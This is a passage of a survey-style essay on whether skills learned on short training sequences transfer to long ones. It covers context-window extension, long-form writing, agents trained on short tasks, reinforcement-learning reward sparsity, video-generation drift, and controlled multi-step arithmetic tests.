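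Technical reports from 2026 show the same spread. *Think Twice* (2026), the report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes extending them from 4,096 to about 160,000 tokens with 18 billion tokens of long documents. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model for mathematics and web search that was trained in stages at 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 tokens. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger token budget, which the developers chose because they believed that training on many tokens at long lengths makes a model better at using long sequences.

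| Source | Context window, in tokens | Training at the longer lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 4K to 16K or 32K | 400 billion tokens |
| Gao and colleagues | 64K, then 512K | 20 billion at each length |
| *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* | 4K to 32K, then 131K | 1.2 trillion, then 660 billion |
| *ZGCM-1* | 16K to 64K, then 256K | 240 billion, then 181 billion |
| *Think Twice* | 4K to 160K | 18 billion |

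The larger totals overstate how much training long sequences require, because developers also use these stages to teach other things. Much of the ZAYA1 total was mathematics, code and worked reasoning. In the last stage of *ZGCM-1*, 128 billion of the 181 billion tokens came from sequences of at most 16,000 tokens, which the developers repeated to preserve ordinary skills. Only 31 billion came from sequences above 64,000 tokens.

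*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens before its context length was extended from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The first stage of the extension drew on a mixture of 100 billion tokens, equal to 1.4% of the pretraining total. A second stage had to restore skill in mathematics, code and reasoning, which can decline during the first. Each token also takes somewhat more compute at longer lengths. Xiong and colleagues measured a 17% loss of speed on their largest model when they went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

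Training a model on short sequences and then extending it to long ones is now routine. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate stage that extended a model's context length from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales the fast and slow rotations in the position encoding differently. Its developers applied YaRN only to the layers that attend to the whole context, not to those that attend to a short window. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compared several model designs and found that training on 5 billion tokens at a length of 32,000 and then 5 billion at 64,000 gave worse results for every design than a single stage at 64,000, probably because the model saw too few tokens at the full length. Small differences in architecture also affected how well the extension worked.

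### Accepting a long text and using it

The Metis-1.6 results show how much these two abilities can differ. The developers measured how well one of the two models, Logos, predicted the end of 131,072-token documents. Before the extension, its average loss (a measure of prediction error) was 5.69, which means the long input had badly disrupted it. After 12 billion tokens of training the loss was 1.51, and after 18 billion it was 1.50, so the model had adapted almost completely.

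Logos's success rate at finding a planted fact in such a document rose from 20% to 69% after 12 billion tokens of training, then slipped to 67%. A second model, Praxis, reached 68% after 6 billion tokens and was at 66% after 18 billion. So both models stopped improving at this task while still missing about a third of the facts. On RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks of adjustable length, Logos scored 84% at 4,000 tokens and 60% at 128,000.

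Would more training have helped? Qiao and colleagues studied this question with 109 training runs on models of five sizes. They trained each model on sequences of 4,000 tokens and then on sequences of 32,000. To measure the use of distant text, they selected tokens that a separate model predicted well when it could see the whole document and badly when it could see only the nearest part. They called a model's perplexity on these tokens LongPPL. Their results fit the formula

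log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B_s/D_s^β + B_l/D_l^γ + C

where N is the size of the model, D_s the number of tokens in short-sequence training and D_l the number in long-sequence training. The other symbols are constants that Qiao and colleagues fitted to the data.

The formula contains evidence for both sides. The second term means that training on short sequences improves the use of distant text, as the training claim predicts. But the third term is a deficit that shrinks only with training on long sequences, however much short text the model has seen. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, because the fitted C is negative and would eventually imply an impossible score. Within the tested range, though, it predicted the results of models more than three times as large as those used to fit it.

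Qiao and colleagues then trained their largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, on about 370 billion tokens of short sequences and 100 billion of long ones. Its RULER score was still rising at the end, mainly because of retrieval tasks of intermediate difficulty. They also took versions from different points in this training and extended each to 128,000 tokens with the same short run of 2.1 billion tokens. The versions with more training at 32,000 generally did better at 128,000, so part of the skill carried over to four times the length. This advantage fluctuated but generally persisted after further training as a search agent or a tool-using agent.

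Training beyond the target length can also help. Gao and colleagues found that training on sequences of up to 512,000 tokens improved results at 64,000, although they note that this may not be the best use of computation. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) tried to teach the use of distant text directly, by adding questions and answers to long documents so that the model had to look back for the information. These documents were used alongside ordinary long texts.

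For context windows, the training claim is largely right about whether models can learn to process longer inputs, and partly right about whether they can learn to use what those inputs contain. A model can learn to process inputs dozens of times longer than before with additional training that is a small fraction of the original. Its ability to use the contents reliably improves more slowly, and the experiments have not shown where more training stops helping.

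### Teaching models to write longer texts

A model that can read 100,000 tokens may be unable to write 3,000 words. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for articles of up to 30,000 words, but all stopped at around 2,000. The models had seen far longer texts in pretraining. Bai and colleagues suspected that the limit came from supervised fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model learns from example requests and answers, because few of those answers exceeded 2,000 words.

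Researchers fine-tuned one model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of the same 180,000 examples. They removed answers longer than 500 words from the first version, 1,000 from the second and 2,000 from the third. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. The 1,000-word limit kept 98% of the examples and the 2,000-word limit kept 99.9%, so adding only about 3,400 examples doubled the maximum output length.

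To go further, Bai and colleagues needed long answers that no available model would write in one go. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o plan a text paragraph by paragraph and then write each paragraph with the earlier ones in view. This gave them 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words. After fine-tuning on these and the original examples, the model could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Bai and colleagues think its output did not go beyond that length because fewer than 100 of the examples were longer than 20,000 words.

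Models fine-tuned on short examples therefore did not produce long outputs. Output length closely followed the longest examples in the fine-tuning data, though only a few long examples were needed to change it. During fine-tuning, a model seems to learn when to end an answer, and that habit can hide an ability to continue.

Quality improved along with length. On requests for more than 4,000 words, the model scored 0 out of 100 for length and 72 for quality without the new examples, and 80 and 77 with them. With the new examples, it still scored higher for quality, 86, on requests for under 500 words, though the long and short requests also differed in subject. GPT-4o did the judging. To check that the long texts were more than a series of unconnected paragraphs, Bai and colleagues measured how well other models predicted them. Prediction improved toward the end of each text, as it should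 if later parts depend on earlier ones.

Training on long examples did not always help. In one test, Bai and colleagues took 6,000 existing texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words, mostly from the web, and had a model write a request that each text might answer. Training on these pairs left the length score for long requests at 0 and slightly lowered quality. Bai and colleagues blame untidy texts and requests unlike those of real users.

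*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports a small further gain on the same benchmark, with an overall score of 85.3 against 84.0 for the best LongWriter model. It also reports that a standard model's outputs fell short of long targets and varied widely in length between attempts.

### Rewarding length and rewarding quality

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. This could suit long texts, because a score can reflect properties of the whole text, such as consistency. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used separate scores for matching a target length, writing quality and format. The format score also penalized repetition, because a model can reach a target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

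The starting model had 32 billion parameters. Its rating on a benchmark of real writing requests rose from 200 to over 600 with reinforcement learning alone, and to about 1,200 when the model also learned to plan before writing. With 30 billion tokens of further pretraining, mainly on books, reports and academic papers, it reached about 1,400. The reinforcement learning took only 150 steps. However, models from the same family scored the writing in training and judged it in the test, so both may miss the same flaws.

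LongWriter-Zero did much worse in a later comparison. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for stories of up to 12,000 words and used a judge from a different company. On a scale where human stories averaged 68.7, LongWriter-Zero scored −27.1. It repeated itself heavily and tended to write far more than requested. Stories are a narrower task than the mixture Wu and colleagues tested, but the result is a reason not to treat length as evidence of coherence.

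Rajendhran and colleagues' own method is a closer test of short-to-long transfer. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on about 1,400 human stories of at most 4,000 words. For each prompt, the model wrote five stories, and another model scored them alongside a human-written story that served as an example of a high score. Training cost under $500 in total. The table gives the average quality scores on the same scale.

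| Requested length | Human stories | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–4,000 words | 68 | 35 | 57 |
| 4,000–8,000 words | 68 | 9 | 48 |
| 8,000–12,000 words | 71 | −12 | 44 |

Training on short stories improved the model's longest stories most. The score fell by 47 points between the shortest and longest requests before training, and by 13 points after it. Scores for human writing did not fall with length, which suggests that longer texts don't score lower just because of their length. But when users asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, the trained model wrote only 72% of the requested number on average, which made its task somewhat easier. Human readers preferred its writing to the original model's but still found contradictory details and confusing transitions. Each result comes from a single training run.

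Supervised fine-tuning on the same stories did badly, with an average score of −60.6, so the training method mattered more than the stories. Models easily learn to produce more words. These results suggest that some of the skill of writing a good long story also carries over from shorter ones, but only if training rewards the right properties.

### Agents trained on short tasks

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) controlled the length of an agent's training tasks more tightly than internet data allows. They built a crafting game in which an agent combines ingredients into new items until it makes the requested item. Some items have several recipes, and the starting inventory contains useless ingredients. A short task takes one to five actions, a middle task six to eight, and a long task at least nine. They trained a language model from random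 weights, using only data from the game.

The table shows the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in eight attempts. A percentage in the first column is the share of available examples of that length that Men and colleagues included.

| Training examples | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 93% | 0.8% | 0% |
| All short, 5% of middle | 94% | 52% | 1.3% |
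| All short, 50% of middle | 94% | 55% | 1.5% |
| All short and middle, 5% of long | 91% | 47% | 11% |
| All short and middle, 50% of long | 99% | 90% | 79% |

Skill at short tasks did not carry over to longer ones, and compounding errors cannot explain the failure. The model trained on short tasks succeeded in 90% of its attempts at them. Even if each of those tasks had needed only one action, a constant error rate per action would mean success in at least 42% of attempts at eight-action tasks. The model succeeded in 0.4% of attempts at middle tasks. It could carry out each recipe but had not learned to connect the recipes into longer plans.

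Adding a few longer examples improved success a lot on middle tasks and less on long ones. The benefit did not extend far beyond the lengths in the training data. With all the short and middle examples, the model completed 88% of attempts at middle tasks and 2% at long ones. Some differences between training mixtures are hard to explain. Adding 5% of the long examples to that mixture cut success on middle tasks from 88% to 42%, and using all the long examples gave worse results on long tasks than using half. Results at particular percentages may therefore not be very stable.

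Two other experiments by Men and colleagues do fit the compounding account, because small changes in the quality of individual decisions had much larger effects on longer tasks. When they trained the model to write out its plan and the state of the inventory before acting, its success rate rose by 9 points on short tasks, 39 on medium-length ones and 46 on long ones. When they trained it on a mix of four kinds of good examples and eight kinds of poor ones, it kept some of its ability on short tasks but almost never completed a medium-length or long one.

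A model trained on internet text has seen many long plans, so it might transfer better than one trained only on a game. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) started from such a model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct. They joined school mathematics problems into chains, with the answer to each problem supplying a number for the next, and rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. The model solved 83% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35%. Part of the shortfall may come from the awkward numbers that chaining can produce.

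| Reinforcement learning on | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 35% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Single problems | 87% | 37% | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| Chains of five | 83% | 43% | 20% | 3% | 1% |
| Random mixture of lengths | 83% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| One to five, in order of length | 86% | 59% | 36% | 19% | 10% |

Training on single problems made the model better at single problems but improved little else. Training on chains of gradually increasing length, known as a curriculum, raised accuracy on chains of five from 4% to 10%. It also helped slightly on chains of six to eight, which were longer than any in training, though the model still solved fewer than 4% of them. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, accuracy rose from 5% to 11%. So a skill such as keeping track of intermediate results does carry over to other tasks once the model has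 learned it, but training on isolated steps did not teach that skill.

### Why a single reward teaches less on a long task

A curriculum helps partly because of how rewards work. In supervised training, the model learns from every token in an example, so a long example teaches more than a short one. In reinforcement learning with one reward at the end, the model gets only that reward whether a run has ten actions or a thousand. Chen and colleagues found throughout the research on long tasks that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as the task grows.

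Training is difficult at the start because successes are rare. Suppose an agent gets each action right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake.

| Actions per run | Chance of success | Runs per success | Total actions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 3 | 29 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 194 | 9,700 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37,600 | 3.8 million |

Many systems use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so none is reinforced. With eight attempts per group, about 97% of groups contain both successes and failures on tasks of 10 actions, but only 4% do on tasks of 50.

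Motwani and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They measure the quality of a training update by its signal-to-noise ratio, which grows in proportion to

N × s

where N is the number of runs in a batch and s is the chance that a run succeeds. If s falls exponentially with length, N must rise exponentially to compensate. Under a curriculum, the model masters each length before moving on to the next, so s stays high and the required N grows only in proportion to length.

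The proof assumes that each position in the chain needs its own skill as well as a shared one, so training on shorter chains cannot teach the skills needed at later positions. This is close to the unfavorable case in Foster and colleagues' theory, where steps do not share a rule. The assumption is probably too pessimistic, since training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 7% to 16%.

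Training on long tasks has other drawbacks even when the agent is good. If it succeeds half the time at both 10 and 100 actions, each verdict is equally informative, but the longer run takes ten times as much computation. The verdict also doesn't identify which actions were responsible, so when a successful run of 100 actions includes several poor ones, training reinforces them along with the rest.

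### Shortening the distance to a reward

The amount of training needed depends on the number of decisions between rewards. Developers can reduce that number without shortening the task, for example by rewarding intermediate results. In Motwani and colleagues' analysis, a reward for every correct step reduces the required number of runs as much as a curriculum does. But someone has to decide what counts as progress on an unfinished task. Chen and colleagues warn that if developers use similar assumptions to train an agent and to evaluate it, an error in those assumptions will not show up in the results.

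A stronger model can also supply the training signal. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts a task and a teacher model gives its own prediction at each token, much as the expert does in DAgger. Men and colleagues found that this worked over a wider range of task lengths and data quality than GRPO, provided the teacher was good and its planning was compatible with the student's. When the teacher relied on recipes that were new to the student, distillation could damage the student's existing skills. The method also requires a model that can already do the task, so it does not explain how the first such model learns.

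*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) instead extracts more information from each finished run. Its method starts from the outcome, estimates which intentions led to it, and compares them with what the model would currently choose. This makes training updates less noisy than using the final reward alone.

Choosing the right long examples may matter as much as having many. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) studied agents that work through a computer's command line. Its method trains an agent on the early part of every recorded run, scores the later parts by the probability the agent already assigns them, and then continues training on a selection of those parts. Training on all the later parts did not consistently make the agent more reliable, which suggests that some long examples are too far beyond the agent's abilities to be useful.

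Motwani and colleagues also varied the proportions in their curriculum while keeping the total number of examples the same. A moderate shift toward shorter chains gave nearly the same accuracy on long ones, but required more training computation. Developers can therefore replace some expensive long examples with extra training on short ones. Most of this evidence comes from games, puzzles and short computer tasks. *AgentGym-RL* (2025), which introduced a framework for training agents in stages, lists longer and more realistic tasks as an open challenge for reinforcement learning. For agents, the experiments support a weaker form of the training claim, which is that a modest amount of practice on long tasks can help a lot, but practice on short tasks alone is a poor substitute.

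## Video generation beyond the length seen in training

Developers have extended output beyond the training length much further in video than in writing or agent work. Models trained on five-second clips now generate videos several minutes long. In one demonstration, a model generated 12 hours of video, more than 8,000 times the length of those clips.

### How a chunk-by-chunk generator works

Most video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in several passes until a picture remains. They work on compressed frames, called latent frames. In Wan2.1, an open model that many of the systems below build on, one latent frame covers about four ordinary frames, or a quarter of a second. Wan2.1 generates five seconds of video, or 21 latent frames, at once. Every frame can draw on every other, so the computation required rises steeply with length.

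A chunk-by-chunk generator avoids that problem. Developers usually make one by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the output of a "teacher", here the original five-second model. The student generates about three latent frames at a time. It starts each chunk from fresh noise and, while removing the noise, uses a cache of its internal representations of recent frames. It then adds the finished chunk to the cache and drops the oldest frames. One common setup keeps 12 latent frames, or three seconds of video. A one-minute video takes 80 chunks, and every chunk after the first continues video that the student generated.

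A drifting video can freeze, lose the identity of its characters, or change in color and brightness. CausVid, an early system of this kind, is known to produce videos that become too bright or too saturated. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Short, Inference Long*, compared several systems on a one-minute video of dogs playing poker. The picture collapsed in two of them, and the dogs gradually lost their individual features in two others. Videos from systems that permanently keep the opening frames in the cache as an anchor can suddenly jump back to the first scene.

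### Evidence that errors compound

Videos from student models usually get worse once they run past the length of the training clips. *Self-Forcing++* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to errors that compound from chunk to chunk. Latent frames consist of continuous numbers, so even an error too small to see can shift the next chunk slightly. *LongLive* (NVIDIA, MIT and other institutions, 2025) also attributes the decline to exposure bias, because the cached frames get noisier as the video goes on.

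The scores reported in *LongLive* only partly fit this explanation. The team generated 60-second videos from a series of prompts and used a separate model to score how well each ten-second segment matched its prompt. An earlier system, trained only on five-second videos, scored 28.5 in the first segment, 23.0 in the fourth and 23.2 in the last. If errors had kept compounding, the score should have kept falling. But the score measures only how well the picture matches the text, so it can miss a loss of detail.

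Compounding is hard to measure in video because a scene has no single correct continuation. It is easier to measure in weather and physics emulators, which are neural networks that predict the next state of the atmosphere, or of a simulated fluid or solid, and then continue from their own prediction. Researchers can compare each step with what really happened. Suppose every step multiplies the existing error by a factor g and adds a new error of 1%. With g at 0.9, the total levels off at 10%. With g at 1 it reaches 100% after 100 steps, and with g at 1.1 after only 26. g depends partly on the system being predicted. Heat spreading through a metal bar smooths out disturbances, so g is below 1. The atmosphere is chaotic, so even a perfect model magnifies a small error in the starting data, until the forecast is no better than a random day from the same season. An emulator's forecast can therefore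 diverge from the actual weather and still be realistic. A video generator only has to produce realistic footage, which makes its task easier in this respect.

Chen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization*, tested whether more training eliminates drift in generated video of the game Minecraft. They trained a model on 18,000 recordings of play, each 1,200 frames long. The model could process 20 frames at a time. It went through the recordings only once, to rule out overfitting, and the researchers saved versions of it during training. Each version then received 100 real frames and generated the next 1,100.

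The researchers tracked effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a model uses in its internal representation of the frames. The calculation takes the strength of each direction, converts the strengths into shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and computes

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10. Two directions with shares of 90% and 10% give only about 1.4, because the weaker one contributes little.

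Effective rank dropped sharply at about the frame where the picture collapsed. Three standard measures of image similarity did not reliably detect that point. Effective rank was highest in the version trained on about 10% of the data. Later versions had a lower effective rank from the start, and it fell faster during a rollout. The quality scores are less clear. Imaging quality fell from 46 after 4,000 training steps to 34 after 8,000, then partly recovered to 44 after 16,000, though Chen, Zhang and Wang describe this as a decline. More training did not eliminate the drift, and at some points it made the results worse.

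A fall in effective rank works as a warning sign of drift, but the experiment does not show that it causes drift. With an added training term that directly rewarded high effective rank, imaging quality after 16,000 steps was 37, lower than without the term. Drift could also cause the fall in rank, since a blank or overexposed frame contains little to represent. Two other training terms, which push the representations toward an even spread, raised imaging quality to about 70 on the same data.

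Chen, Zhang and Wang's improved model kept its quality through one-minute rollouts while still continuing from its own frames. This suggests that drift is not a structural limitation of generating video this way, although they conclude that it is. More training of the same kind did not fix the original model. They suspect it had learned to copy the last frame, which already gives a good prediction because neighboring frames are so alike.

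### Early frames are the hardest to predict

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a video generator called Loong. They converted ten seconds of low-resolution video, or 65 frames, into about 4,350 tokens, and trained the model to predict each token from a text description and all earlier tokens. The average loss was highest in the first 17 frames and lowest in the last 16, so the early frames were harder to predict than the later ones.

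In video generation, most of the difficulty comes in the early frames. From a caption such as "a dog swimming", the model has to choose the dog's breed, the color of the water and the position of the camera. After that, most of each new frame follows from the one before. In training on 65-frame clips, the easier frames, 18 to 65, supplied about 70% of the tokens and dominated training, so the early frames came out badly. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by training first on still images, then on 17-frame clips and finally on 65-frame clips, where they gave errors in the first 17 frames double weight.

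A video model can have low loss on late frames and still be unstable in a long rollout, because the loss measures predictions from real earlier frames. Suppose a model makes each chunk 0.5% brighter than it should be. In training, this error is negligible because every prediction starts from a correctly exposed frame. In a rollout of 80 chunks, it compounds and makes the picture 49% brighter. If the errors were random and as often dark as bright, they would typically add up to only about 4.5%. The damage therefore depends on whether the errors go in the same direction and whether the model corrects them, and the training loss doesn't measure either.

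Loong also shows that a failure that looks like compounding can have a simpler cause. To go beyond ten seconds, the researchers first had the model continue directly from the last tokens of the previous clip, and quality fell severely. Those tokens depend on the frames before them, but the model was trained to start from tokens that begin a new clip. They fixed this mismatch by decoding the last five frames into images and re-encoding them. Errors still accumulated, so they also limited the model to the 50 most probable tokens at each step. Always taking the single most probable token was more stable but produced almost no motion.

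The front-loading of difficulty in Loong also concerns only videos in which a single scene continues. A cut to a new location would require the model to generate a new scene, so a film with a hundred scenes would be difficult at the start of each one.

### Training on the model's own videos

One remedy, used in *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is to have the student generate each training video from its own imperfect earlier frames, as it would in use. But the training videos were only as long as the teacher's five-second clips, so training did not include the drift that appears later.

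Cui and colleagues extended this in *Self-Forcing++*. The student first generates a video much longer than five seconds, including any drift that occurs. The method then picks a random five-second stretch, adds noise to it, and compares how the teacher and a model of the student's output would remove that noise. It uses the difference to adjust the student so that such stretches look more like the teacher's clips. The teacher doesn't need to process the whole video, because each comparison covers only five seconds.

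The method produced 100-second videos, 20 times as long as the teacher model's, without any long training videos. With more computation it reached 4 minutes and 15 seconds, the longest video that Wan2.1's position encoding allows. The method teaches the model to recover from errors much as DAgger does, with the teacher as the expert.

*LongLive* applies the same idea one clip at a time. The student generates five seconds of video and is updated using the teacher's feedback on that clip. It then continues from the stored cache, repeating both steps until the video reaches 60 seconds. Each update is based only on the newest clip, so memory use does not grow with the video's length. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model this way took 32 GPU-days, spread over 64 GPUs. The trained model could generate videos up to four minutes long.

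Training on long rollouts may not even be necessary. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) reports videos of several minutes from a training window of only five seconds, with steadier subjects and backgrounds than Self Forcing produced. For the appearance of a continuing scene, the evidence supports the front-loaded account's claim about training. A modest amount of the right training extends the length many times over, although none of these student models learned from scratch and all relied on a teacher already trained on a great deal of video.

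### Extending a video without further training

Other methods change how the model runs without retraining it. One is FLEX, by Li, Fu and colleagues. Its first part adjusts the rotary position encoding, which these video models share with many language models. This encoding marks position by rotating pairs of numbers at different speeds. In a clip of 21 latent frames, most pairs do not complete a single turn, so a longer video brings angles that the model never saw in training. FLEX slows the slow pairs further to keep their angles within the trained range, but leaves the fast pairs alone because they distinguish one frame from the next. Slowing all pairs equally made videos nearly static.

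FLEX also changes the starting noise. Within a chunk, each latent frame starts from the negative of the previous frame's noise, which doubles the average squared difference between neighboring frames' noise and encourages motion. Finally, FLEX keeps the opening frames in the cache as an anchor to hold the scene in place. On one-minute videos, FLEX raised Self Forcing's overall quality score from 80.5 to 82.7, matching LongLive, which had trained on rollouts of that length. None of the three parts teaches the model to recover from errors, though the first removes a source of them.

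Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UltraViCo*, studied models that generate the whole video at once. Quality fell when they asked for videos two to five times the training length. Errors passed from chunk to chunk cannot explain this, because no frame continues from a finished earlier one. Zhao and colleagues found that with more frames, the model spreads its attention too thinly, which blurs detail and mixes nearby motion with unrelated movement far away.

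In support of this explanation, they showed that blocking more of the attention to frames outside the training range steadily improved both picture and motion. Their method, UltraViCo, weakens this attention instead of blocking it. It multiplies positive attention scores for those distant frames by a constant, usually 0.9, before the model converts the scores into weights. At four times the training length, it raised a measure of motion in Wan2.1 from 11 to 47, close to the 51 at the training length. Imaging quality rose only from 55 to 59, against 70 at the training length. Suppressing distant frames too strongly also caused errors, such as a car's spare tire disappearing in one video.

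UltraViCo's success in removing a cause of errors suggests that not every decline with length comes from compounding. It is weaker evidence that length adds little difficulty once a model has learned coherence, because it was tested only up to a few times the training length and did not fully restore quality.

### Anchors and the 12-hour video

An anchor lets the student refer to the opening of the video as it generates each new chunk. The opening contains no accumulated error, so colors and objects drift less. *LongLive* found that anchors worked only after training on long rollouts. In FLEX they helped without such training, perhaps because FLEX also changes the position encoding.

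Anchors introduced a new failure. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *LoL* that LongLive and Self-Forcing++ with anchors both jumped back to the opening scene at latent frames 132 and 201, about 33 and 50 seconds into the video, regardless of the prompt or starting noise. Accumulated errors would have caused jumps at different times in different videos, so the fixed timing suggests that the position encoding is the cause.

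Each pair of numbers in the encoding turns like the hand of a clock. At most distances from the anchor the hands point in different directions, which tells the model that the anchor is far away. At some distances many of them line up again. Cui and colleagues measure this with

C(Δ) = |(1/K) Σ exp(jωᵢΔ)|

where Δ is the distance in latent frames, K the number of pairs, ωᵢ the speed of pair i and j the imaginary unit. C equals 1 when all the hands agree. The jumps occurred almost exactly at local peaks of C. At those frames, nearly all of the model's attention heads, which normally look for different things, focused on the anchor together and copied it.

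Changing the speeds for all heads equally only moved the jumps to other frames. Cui and colleagues instead gave each head its own randomly altered speeds, so that the heads no longer lined up at the same time. In 100-second videos from LongLive, this cut the average size of the jumps from 30.5 to 3.9 on their scale without retraining, and left the amount of motion unchanged. They then removed the limit of 4 minutes and 15 seconds by generating positions and noise as the video went along, and made videos up to 12 hours long, including one of a wingsuit flyer in a mountain valley.

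At 16 frames per second, a 12-hour video has about 58,000 chunks. If each chunk carried a 0.01% risk of permanent collapse, only about 0.3% of such videos would reach the end. If the 12-hour example is typical, the risk per chunk is far lower. But the measurements in *LoL* cover videos of 75 and 100 seconds, and a few long demonstrations cannot establish a failure rate.

The result is also weaker evidence of long-horizon coherence than its length suggests. The student's context contains three anchor frames and at most nine other latent frames (a little over two seconds of video). So apart from the growing distance to the anchor, generating the twelfth hour is the same problem as generating the second minute. LoL removes one cause of failure and relies on the anchor to prevent the others. A flight through an endless valley also requires almost nothing new to happen.

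### Appearance, memory and story

The limits are clearest when an object leaves the picture. The project page for *Self-Forcing++* reports that objects can change after being hidden for a long time, and that even visible objects may slowly change in very long videos. The model also performs poorly on videos with several events. In *LoL*, Cui and colleagues call long-term memory an unsolved problem, especially for videos several hours long. *LongLive* can introduce new events, but the user has to supply them as new prompts.

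Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Mode Seeking meets Mean Seeking for Fast Long Video Generation*, argue that a teacher model limited to five-second clips cannot fix this, because a one-minute video contains new events and their consequences, which no clip that short shows. They generated 30-second videos from 200 prompts and scored them with a standard automatic measure, which compared the subject's appearance across frames, and with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which rated each video's consistency.

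| Method | Subject consistency (0–1) | Amount of motion (0–1) | Consistency judged by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real long videos | 0.97 | 0.94 | 77 |
| Cai and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.95 | 75 |
| LongLive | 0.97 | 0.64 | 63 |
| CausVid | 0.97 | 0.86 | 39 |
| Self Forcing | 0.95 | 0.91 | 38 |

The methods score almost the same on the automatic measure, but their Gemini scores differ by a factor of two. Cai and colleagues note that oversaturated or nearly static videos can score well on automatic consistency. LongLive had the least motion in the table, which supports the suspicion that anchored systems stay stable partly by generating less motion. In FLEX, however, adding anchors raised the motion score from 32 to 41. A high motion score doesn't show that the story advances, because a flyer can move for hours without anything else happening.

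The model trained only on real long videos got the highest Gemini score, but its pictures were blurrier. Cai and colleagues therefore trained one part of their model on more than 100,000 real videos, averaging 31 seconds, and another part on the five-second teacher to keep each short stretch sharp. When they left out the real long videos, the automatic consistency score fell only from 0.962 to 0.958, and they did not report a Gemini score for that version. The evidence for training on long videos therefore comes mainly from comparing methods that also differ in other ways.

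Even when trained on long videos, the model failed at some tasks that depend on events. When asked to show someone returning to a landmark, it could generate a new place instead of the one it had shown before. This is the same kind of problem as the coat that changes color in *LongForcing*.

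## Controlled tests that lengthen a task without making its steps harder

Long tasks often have harder steps as well as more of them, so a lower success rate on long tasks doesn't show that length caused the failures. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have built artificial tasks in which every step is easy and mainly the number of steps varies.

### A running total with the plan supplied

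Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). To test execution alone, they gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or supply any knowledge, because it was given both the words to look up and the dictionary. The researchers could lengthen the task by adding turns or giving more words per turn.

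In the first test, the models received one word per turn and answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest of the seven models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, well above the model's error rate on the first turn.

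Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first turn. The gains showed no sign of shrinking as models got larger, although each model family had only three or four sizes to compare. The task required no knowledge, so the larger models can't have done better by knowing more.

The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. When the researchers supplied the numbers and the models only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when the models also had to look up the numbers. The main difficulty was keeping track of a changing value while doing something else.

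Panda, Kadasi and colleagues found a more gradual decline on a similar task. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), they gave 15 models written-out arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. If every step had the same chance of error, 63% accuracy at 5 steps would imply an error rate of about 9% per step, and the models would almost never succeed at 95 steps.

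The later steps may still have carried appreciable risk, because an average over different models and problems can hide a steeper decline. Suppose a third of attempts fail regardless of length and the rest have a constant error rate of 1.3% per step. Average accuracy would then be 62% at 5 steps and 19% at 95, close to the measured values.

### Earlier mistakes make later ones more likely

In the running-total test, accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. Since an old mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong, the falling accuracy means the models were getting worse at the step itself.

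Accuracy may have declined because the context was getting longer, because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was equally long in every version, so any difference in accuracy between versions came from the errors. When the history had no errors, any decline since the first turn came from length.

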